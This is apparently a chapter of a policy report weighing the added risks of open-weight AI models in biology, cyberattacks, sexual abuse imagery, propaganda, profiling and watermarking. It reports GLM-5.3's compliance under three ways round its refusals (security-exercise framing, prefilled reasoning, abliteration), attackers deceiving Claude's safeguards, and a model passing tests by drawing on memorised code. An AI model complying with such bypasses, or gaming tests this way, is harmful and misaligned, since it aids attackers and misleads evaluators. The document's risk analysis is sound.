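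In that case, it would matter whether the chatbot is open and whether the design tool is open. The host of a closed chatbot could refuse to let it operate an open design tool for a suspicious customer. Someone with an open chatbot and an open tool would face no such check, and an expert might not need the chatbot.

Developers of open biological models have mainly tried to make them safer by restricting the training data. The training data for Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this kind of filtering works by measuring whether a model could recognise patterns in viral sequences, predict the effects of mutations, and predict how severe a virus would be. In some cases fine-tuning quickly restored what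 the filtering had removed, and the filtered model still contained some useful information.

Filtering looked more durable in the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, partly because the missing expert text was hard to replace. An attacker who wants to retrain a genome model can download many viral genomes from public databases for free, so leaving them out of the original training data may offer little protection.

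For now, the tools' limitations are a better safeguard than the protections added to open models. In its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026*, NTI doubts that such protections will be robust enough to prevent misuse, but says that poor data, the complexity of living things and the models' inability to reason far beyond their training examples still hold the technology back. NTI also expects gaps in the data to widen the divide between open and proprietary tools. Companies that can afford to run their own experiments would then have the most capable models and decide who could use them.

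## Cyberattacks

An attacker can plan and carry out a cyberattack entirely on a computer, whereas making a biological virus requires a laboratory. A model that can write a working attack therefore supplies most of what an unskilled attacker lacks. Researchers can also measure this ability more directly than they can measure a model's biological abilities, by letting the model attack a practice system and recording how far it gets.

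Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little to the risk of cyberattacks, but by August 2026 an open-weight model could turn flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

### What the tests measure

A vulnerability is an error in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a program that uses it, for instance to steal files or take over a machine. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have published detailed measurements of what open models can do with vulnerabilities, based mainly on three kinds of test.

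AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. To compare new models with old ones, AISI uses 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight typically need someone with ten or more years in the field. A model gets five attempts at each task.

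ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well AI models can write exploits for 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it only has to work out how to exploit the flaw, not find it. It earns partial credit for steps such as crashing the program. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

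In the third kind of test, a cyber range, the model attacks a simulated network. "The Last Ones", a range that both institutes use, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

The range has no security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Its designers also made sure that it can be completed. A high score therefore shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network, but not that it could get through a well-guarded one. To a smaller degree, the results also understate what open models can do, because AISI did not tune them to do well on its tests, as a determined attacker might.

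### Four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer figure comes from tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind.

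| Open model | Test | Comparison with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several benchmarks combined | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
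| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The last row does not fit AISI's headline figure. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not among the best closed models at cyberattacks, so V4-Pro's lag on this test must be longer than seven months. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. Still, both open models did worse on the long attack than on the short tasks, and the long attack is more like what a criminal would need to do.

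How GLM-5.2 compares with leading American models depends on the test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found it level with those models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI found it well behind at writing exploits, with a score of 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders.

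These lags describe past progress and may not hold in future. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had ever observed, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make similar jumps.

The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI repeated the request until it complied. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused during ten exploit-writing tasks with up to 300 rounds of work on each. Its refusals seem to depend on whether a request sounds malicious, and an attacker can easily word a request so that it doesn't. CAISI had not removed any of the refusals trained into the weights, so people who do remove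 them would encounter even fewer.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest exploits

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, the two institutes jointly tested the model and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best closed models.

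However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If the rate were 10% and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The lack of defenders in the test greatly limits what this result shows, because a real company might notice the failed attempts.

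The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for the gap. An American official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of exploit writing. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards can also protect people by keeping dangerous skills from the open models that learn from it, a benefit Harris does not discuss. But the explanation rests on an allegation, and the developer of an open model can also teach it these skills directly.

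### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai did so within weeks. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says the model uses the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from further training. The page describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise security tasks to get better at finding vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that Z.ai was surprised by how much the model also improved at exploiting them.

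Z.ai's own scores show the same difference between finding and exploiting:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: writing exploits for V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed out of 869, with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the leading closed models at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind at exploiting them. Figures from its developer, Z.ai, warrant some caution. On ExploitBench, for instance, Z.ai credited the model with everything it achieved across several versions of a task. But GLM-5.3's score is close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, and later tests by outsiders also found similar results for the two models.

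Z.ai held the weights back while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners controlled access in the meantime. It planned to wait two weeks, but noze's article *GLM-5.3* says the weights came out on 25 August, three days early. According to Baptista and Chen, who reported on the launch, the safeguards included systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the downloaded model, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used it.

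Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, saying they needed an "open shield". It said its models had found over 2,400 vulnerabilities, including some in Linux and other widely used software, and offered to scan open-source projects for more. It also argued that small security teams should have these tools, not just organisations chosen by a closed developer. This argument has some force, because a volunteer who maintains free software may never get onto a list of trusted partners. However, defenders could have used GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service even if the company had kept the weights private. Releasing the weights also let them run the model privately, adapt it, and use it without relying on anyone else to keep it available.

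### Anthropic's tests

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. They concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. It also reports that GLM-5.3 took control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks on a private Anthropic test, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Mythos Preview scored 6% on the same test and Kimi K3 scored zero.

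Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 as an attacker might. In one session, it worked for about a day with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. In another session, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model turned them into a working exploit in eight hours. The work took 20 minutes of the researcher's time and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

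The researchers then tried three ways to get past the refusals. GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request but complied 64% of the time when they described the attack as an authorised security exercise. Compliance rose to 92% when they wrote the start of the model's private reasoning and let it continue. The third method, abliteration, alters the weights to weaken a model's tendency to refuse. The altered model complied every time and kept broadly similar scientific ability. Anthropic says these attacks did not work on its safeguarded Claude models, though nobody outside Anthropic could try abliteration on Claude because its weights are not public.

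The exploit results are close enough to call a tie, since a difference of 6 successes in 410 attempts, or 2 in 100, could easily be chance. But Mythos Preview dates from April, so GLM-5.3 matched it about four months later, in August. GLM-5.3 is well behind later closed models in Z.ai's own table. Kumari reports that CAISI, in its assessment of 17 September, also found a lag of about four months in overall hacking ability and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in this field so far.

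The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that required many connected steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Closed models had done much better in similar but not identical tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports another result of 12 out of 12. The gap looks widest on long attacks, as it did in AISI's tests of earlier open models.

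Irregular also found evidence that some tests may overstate how well models find real vulnerabilities. It had planted errors in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can help it notice what has changed. Such memory would not help it find an error the original programmers had made. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem does not necessarily make open models look better than closed ones.

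Tom's Hardware speculates that the report may reflect hostility from developers of closed models toward the cheaper open models that are taking their customers. That possibility is a good reason to want independent checks. CAISI's findings broadly agree with Anthropic's on the model's abilities, but the claim that Claude withstood the same attacks has less outside support.

Before Anthropic published its tests, the DeepLearning.AI article suggested that the fear of open models might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had never achieved arbitrary code execution. That was fair evidence about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3's results show that such evidence can quickly go out of date.

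### What attackers could already get

Testers measured these lags against closed models whose outer safeguards they had switched off. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but an attacker can't buy a closed model without those safeguards, and some of the American models in CAISI's comparison with GLM-5.3 were available only to vetted users. An open model can therefore be four months behind and still give attackers more help than any closed model they can access.

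How much GLM-5.3 added to what attackers could do depends on how often the safeguards of closed models fail. If they never failed, the best alternative in August 2026 would have been an earlier open model, such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, neither of which had succeeded on Anthropic's test of taking over programs. GLM-5.3 would then have added a good deal. It would have added much less if attackers could reliably get round a closed model's safeguards.

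The controls on a closed model seem to make attacks harder and shorter without preventing them. Anthropic's simple attacks on Claude failed, but the GTG-1002 spies had got past its safeguards with a more elaborate deception and used the model until Anthropic noticed and banned them. The controls also hinder defenders, who often need to ask for the same things as attackers.

Harris's third premise was probably true for advanced exploit writing in August 2026, because attackers had no equally capable model that they could use without restrictions. This supports his argument better than any evidence available when he wrote the article. The premise applies to much less of ordinary cybercrime. A criminal who sends fraudulent emails or tries stolen passwords does not need a new Chrome exploit, and models that anyone could already download are good enough for those tasks. The premise also became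 weaker for later open models once GLM-5.3 was public.

### What it costs to run

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert objects that weights do not reproduce a leading AI system unless the user also has the computing power and software tools. Tom's Hardware similarly notes that GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home computer, and considers eight H200 processors necessary to run it. These would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. Tom's Hardware calculates that generating 100 million tokens on rented processors, at 100 tokens a second, would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422.

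AISI's estimate is very different. A run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models it used for comparison. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the machine is used. Tom's Hardware assumes that it writes only one stream of text at a time, which works out at about $84 per million tokens. If the same machine handled 20 tasks at once without slowing down, the cost would fall to about $4.20 per million, though in practice each task would slow down somewhat. Commercial hosts share their machines between many customers this way. They also charge much less for text a model reads than for text it writes, and a model working through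 a long attack rereads a lot of text. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million tokens that GLM-5.3 writes and $0.26 per million that it rereads.

An attacker can run a long attack for less than $100 on a commercial host, although the host may keep records. Complete privacy costs more, perhaps thousands of dollars for a campaign lasting several days. That would deter many hobbyists, but it is a small expense for a government or a successful extortion gang.

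Removing a model's safeguards adds little to the cost of a cyberattack. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove them from GLM-5.3-Flash by abliteration. Most attackers don't have to spend even that, because several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

The need for tools is also a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Z.ai ran many of its own tests of GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an open model can work with software made for a closed one. The Chinese-speaking attackers who breached ten organisations used an open-source attack framework. Lambert's objection is more convincing about scale, because attacking thousands of companies at once takes a great many processors as well as the weights.

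### Attacks traced to open models

Those ten breaches and the two-week attack on a European telecoms company are the clearest known cases of attackers using open-weight models. In the telecoms case, the exposed session transcripts are unusually direct evidence of which model the attacker used, but they don't show who the attacker was.

A third case is less certain. In August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had linked an automated attack on Taiwan's government to open-source AI agents. These agents are software that gives a model instructions and tools, and they can also direct a closed model. The finding therefore does not establish that the attack used an open-weight model. Investigators would need evidence like the telecoms transcripts, or records from the company that hosted the model, to settle that.

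None of the three cases shows that open models have increased the number of successful attacks. The attackers might have managed with a closed model, as GTG-1002 did, or with ordinary hacking tools. But the small number of known cases is weak evidence that few exist, because an attacker who runs a model privately may leave no trace of using it.

### Does the lag give defenders time?

AISI describes the lag before open models catch up as preparation time. If a developer first gives defenders access to a model with a dangerous ability, the defenders can find and repair vulnerabilities before an open model offers the same ability to everyone. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, trusted organisations used the model to find over 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 came out.

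Software suits this plan better than biology does because patches spread faster than vaccines, but after finding a vulnerability, a company still has to write a patch and its customers have to install it. In a hypothetical case, the lag is four months, and a company waits one month for access to the closed model, then spends two months finding errors and writing patches. Its customers have one month left to install them. With a seven-month lag they would have four months, so shortening the lag by three months cuts the time for installation by three-quarters.

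Patches can also help attackers. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch repaired, and then attack people who have not yet installed it. ExploitBench measures almost exactly this skill, since it gives the model both the flaw and the patch. The exploit that GLM-5.3-Flash wrote for $20.40 also began with public information about known flaws. If defenders use their head start to publish thousands of patches, those who update slowly, such as hospitals and small businesses, could be in more danger once a capable open model arrives.

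The length of the lag is also hard to plan around. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench in about two months, without a new pretrained model. A defender who relied on the Kimi K3 results in late July would have expected more time than they got. Closed developers can also lengthen the lag by advancing faster. Defenders then keep their head start, but the models that eventually reach attackers are more capable too.

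Preparation time therefore helps most the organisations that have early access to the best closed models and can install patches quickly. Everyone else would benefit more from software that updates automatically and from capable models, open or closed, that defenders can use without special connections.

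## Sexual imagery, disinformation and surveillance

Making a fake sexual image, a piece of propaganda or a profile of a private citizen takes much less capability than writing a browser exploit. People have been doing all three with AI for years, so researchers can study the harm that has already happened and how much of it came from open models. The best evidence is about sexual images.

### Why offenders choose open models

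The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who make such material with AI. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that these systems run on the offender's own computer, accept any request and have no meaningful moderation. Offenders can also fine-tune them to depict a particular child.

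A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, has made this kind of fine-tuning cheap. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If *W* is the table of weights in one layer of the model, the altered layer uses:

*W* + *B* × *A*

*B* and *A* are much smaller tables, and training changes only those two. A layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers. If *B* has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, together they contain only 16,000. A home computer can therefore do the training, and people can easily share the small file.

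In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 customised models on a single dark web forum. Some reproduced the faces of child actors or known abuse victims. Offenders have trained LoRAs on images of a woman the charity calls Olivia, taken when she was between three and eight years old. She is now in her twenties, and strangers can still use these LoRAs to make new abuse images of her.

Some of these forums ban members who try to make abuse images with hosted models such as Grok Imagine, because the company could trace them. Many hackers accept that risk to get a better model, but these offenders mostly don't. This is the clearest case of monitoring keeping people away from closed models. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) argues that the anonymity of local models also makes offending more likely, based on theories of offending rather than measurement.

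### Stable Diffusion and its training data

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is the open model most closely tied to this problem. A year later the charity's technology chief, Dan Sexton, believed that the AI abuse images it had seen came from open-source software that offenders had downloaded and modified, according to CARE's *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles* (2023). In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety group Thorn reported that photorealistic AI abuse images made up less than 1% of the files in the offender communities they had sampled, but that the share was growing.

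In December 2023 David Thiel of the Observatory examined LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion captioned web images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. He compared the images with databases of known abuse material and had a Canadian child-protection centre check the matches. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000.

Thiel did not claim that these images explained what the model could do. A generator that has learned about children and about adult sexual activity can combine the two, even if its training data contains no abuse images. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove almost all material on one of the two subjects from the training data. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but many users kept using the older version.

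Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people had already uploaded their own copies. Several months later, the model still had over 3 million downloads a month there, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

### How fast abuse imagery is growing

In 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. The number of such videos they found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Of the 2025 AI videos, 65% were in Category A, the most extreme category under British law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the analysts saw that year. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that they found 6,310 AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in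 all of 2025.

The counts depend partly on where the analysts looked, and leave out whatever offenders keep on their own machines or send in encrypted messages. But extra searching alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443. AI-made material is still a small part of the problem. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, and a single report can cover many images.

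### Thirty-five thousand deepfake models

Hawkins and his co-authors, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied models that people had fine-tuned to depict real individuals. They searched Civitai, a website for sharing image models, for models tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders used the tag loosely, applying it to one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

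The team also labelled about 2,000 deepfake models by hand, and 96% of them depicted women. Most did not openly advertise a sexual purpose. Among the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had "nude". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hid what the models were for. That is plausible, but it means nobody knows what share of the downloads led to sexual images. The researchers made no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and a single download could produce none or thousands. (Hawkins also worked for Google DeepMind during the study, though Google did not fund or contribute to it.)

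The website Civitai promised to remove all deepfakes of real people, including the 35,000 models in the study, according to a note added to Hawkins and colleagues' press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). Removing the models doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded, but it makes the models harder for newcomers to find, which matters if most users have little technical skill.

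### Grok

The largest known burst of sexualised AI images came from a hosted system. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly on X.

The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, included men and children as well as women in its estimate, which is reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 (about 65%) as sexualised. Applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok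 made in 11 days gives about 3 million sexualised images.

With a sample that large, chance would rarely shift the 65% by more than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" is a much bigger source of uncertainty, because the word covers a woman in a bikini as well as a naked one. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the count for children as 23,000. That is only half a percent of the total, or about 100 images in the sample, so the count is less precise than the 65%.

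The figures for open and closed models measure such different things that nobody can simply add or compare them:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | AI images and videos judged to be realistic child sexual abuse | 8,029 | 2025 |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Downloads of "Celebrity" models from Civitai | 14.9 million | Late 2022 to end of 2024 |
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women made by Grok | At least 1.8 million | 9 days |
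| CCDH | All sexualised images made by Grok | About 3 million | 11 days |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of children made by Grok | About 23,000 | 11 days |

For instance, the charity counts only images that its analysts have found and judged against a legal standard, whereas the CCDH figure is an estimate of all the images Grok made that met a looser definition. The first and last rows therefore don't show that Grok made more child abuse material in 11 days than everyone else made in a year.

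### How much of the harm comes from open models?

None of these sources breaks sexual imagery down by the type of model that made it. Evidence from offender forums suggests that open models produce most of the most serious child abuse material, at least among people who take care not to be caught. Grok has produced so many sexualised images of adults that open models cannot account for nearly all of the harm from such images, though they might have seemed to when Kapoor and colleagues examined the subject in early 2024.

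"Nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, make it even harder to measure how much of the harm involves open models. A customer uses one through a website or app, as with any closed model, but the service may be running an altered open model on its own servers. Children appear to be suffering more from fakes in general. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These reports include images edited without AI and do not identify the tool used.

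The Grok case is also evidence about whether a host's controls prevent serious harm. xAI could have blocked these requests from the start, but for more than two weeks it failed to do so effectively. Using Grok took less skill than installing Stable Diffusion, and the images went straight to a large audience. Anyone forecasting how much harm closed models will cause therefore has to consider what their hosts actually do, not only what they could do.

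xAI's unused power to restrict Grok still had some value, because other people could press the company to use it. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026, and The Independent reports that it promised to stop Grok from editing pictures of people in revealing clothes. Engadget reported that users could still undress people in images with the separate Grok app. A regulator could keep pressing xAI to fix that, but no company can restrict every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

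### The elections of 2024

Harris wrote in late 2023 that AI misinformation could have "catastrophic effects" on elections, and expected Russia, China and Iran to target the many elections due in 2024. His main example was a fake recording that circulated two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss buying votes. Harris wrote that the clip might have influenced a very close result.

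Robert Fico's party won by about five percentage points, so the result was not especially close. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, argued that Slovak voters were already unusually receptive to pro-Russian disinformation and that politicians helped to spread the clip. The clip may still have changed some votes, but Harris doesn't say what software made it, so the case isn't evidence about open models. The best-known American example is a January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. The man who made it told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator that runs as a hosted service.

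After the 2024 elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of political deepfakes. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that producing the same content without AI, by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each deceptive case.

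This is good evidence that AI was not essential to the deepfakes that journalists noticed. It is weaker evidence about fakes that circulated only in private messages, or about text, which leaves few signs of its origin. The review also didn't sort the cases by open and closed models or measure their effect on voters. Both researchers had worked on the marginal-risk paper earlier that year, and they used much the same method here. The catastrophe that Harris warned of did not visibly happen in 2024, although he had said only that it could.

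### Who runs influence operations, and on what

Harris was right that governments and their contractors would use AI for propaganda, but many of the known cases involve closed models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, had used its models to write posts and articles, translate them or fix code. None had gained much of an audience by doing so. The French advertising company that used Claude to run fake news sites is a later example.

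Companies that host models can find only the operations that use their own services, so these reports would show closed models being used even if most propagandists had switched to open ones. At least one operation has switched. Recorded Future, a security company, reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. Because CopyCop ran the models itself, no AI company could cut off its access. Investigators still found the network, because propaganda has to appear in public and the websites left traces.

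### Can a small open model persuade?

Harris also warned that people could fine-tune open models to be more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers measured how much their opinions moved compared with those of people who had no such conversation.

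In one of their techniques, they trained a second model, called a reward model, on earlier conversations in which participants had stated their views before and after. The chatbot then drafted several replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this help, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop, persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o, then a leading closed model.

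This supports Harris on an important point. Training can make up for a small model's disadvantage, so a propagandist does not need to wait for open models to catch up. But the training required thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which are much harder to collect than photographs of a celebrity. A hobbyist probably couldn't afford to collect them, though a government could. If someone published a reward model, however, nobody else would need to collect the data.

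The study gives less support to another of his worries, that private models would make propaganda "highly personalized". Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect on average. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked far better, although the most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

### Reaching people is the harder part

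Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants. A propagandist has to find an audience that will listen without being paid, and a better model doesn't automatically provide one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign spends $1,000 on writing and $9,000 on advertisements and fake accounts. If a free model does all the writing, the campaign can move that $1,000 to distribution and, at the same price per reader, reach 11% more people. If it instead uses the model to write ten times as many posts, most of them may go unread.

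Harris accepts much of this. He writes that most of the harms he describes need a "distribution channel", such as a social network or messaging app, and many of his proposals address these channels rather than models. For instance, he proposes that platforms label AI content and limit how far unverified accounts can spread their posts. Such rules would work the same way whether a propagandist used an open model, a closed one or a team of writers.

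AI may also make disinformation easier to distribute. Fake accounts that can hold a conversation attract more interest than ones that only repeat slogans, and they may be harder for platforms to detect. The Chinese studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles wanted money, but a political campaign could copy its method with an open model. The lack of visible damage in 2024 is therefore weaker evidence about later elections, in which models could do more to find and hold an audience.

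Unlike propaganda, sexual images can do great harm without a large audience. A fake picture sent to one class group chat can be enough to humiliate a pupil, so limits on distribution can protect an electorate fairly well from propaganda and still not prevent this harm. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

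### Profiling people

Harris also lists profiling among the dangers of open models, and language models are good at inferring personal details from what people write. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues (2023) had models read the Reddit comments of 520 people and infer facts such as each person's home location, age and income. GPT-4 was correct about 85% of the time, and the largest Llama 2 model about two-thirds of the time.

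So in 2023 a closed model was better at profiling people. Its host might not have noticed anything wrong, because businesses routinely sort customers by age and income. Harris stresses that hosts can limit each user's usage, but companies also sell bulk processing to customers who need it.

People who run a model on their own hardware can keep their work secret, and no provider can cut off their access. A thief can analyse a stolen database without sharing it with an American company that might inform the police, and a security service can do the same with its citizens' phone records. The Malian surveillance system that kept operating after Anthropic's ban ran on a local model.

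That case is serious, but there are few others with public evidence about the model involved, and it's unclear how much the local model added in this one. States were tracking phones and reading messages long before language models existed. Victims of surveillance also rarely learn how they were selected, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Harris's claim is plausible here, but nobody has tested it properly yet.

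### Removing watermarks

Open models weaken watermarking partly because their users can make content that was never watermarked. Harris points out that some open image generators add the watermark with a single line of code, which anyone can delete. He mentions a more durable approach, Stable Signature, which builds the watermark into the model, but fine-tuning might remove that too.

The second way is to remove the watermark from content that a closed model has made. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Xuandong Zhao, Kexun Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adds random noise to the image, which destroys a faint watermark along with some detail, and then uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean picture. The method worked against several watermarks hidden in an image's pixels, but watermarks that alter the picture's content more noticeably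 held up better.

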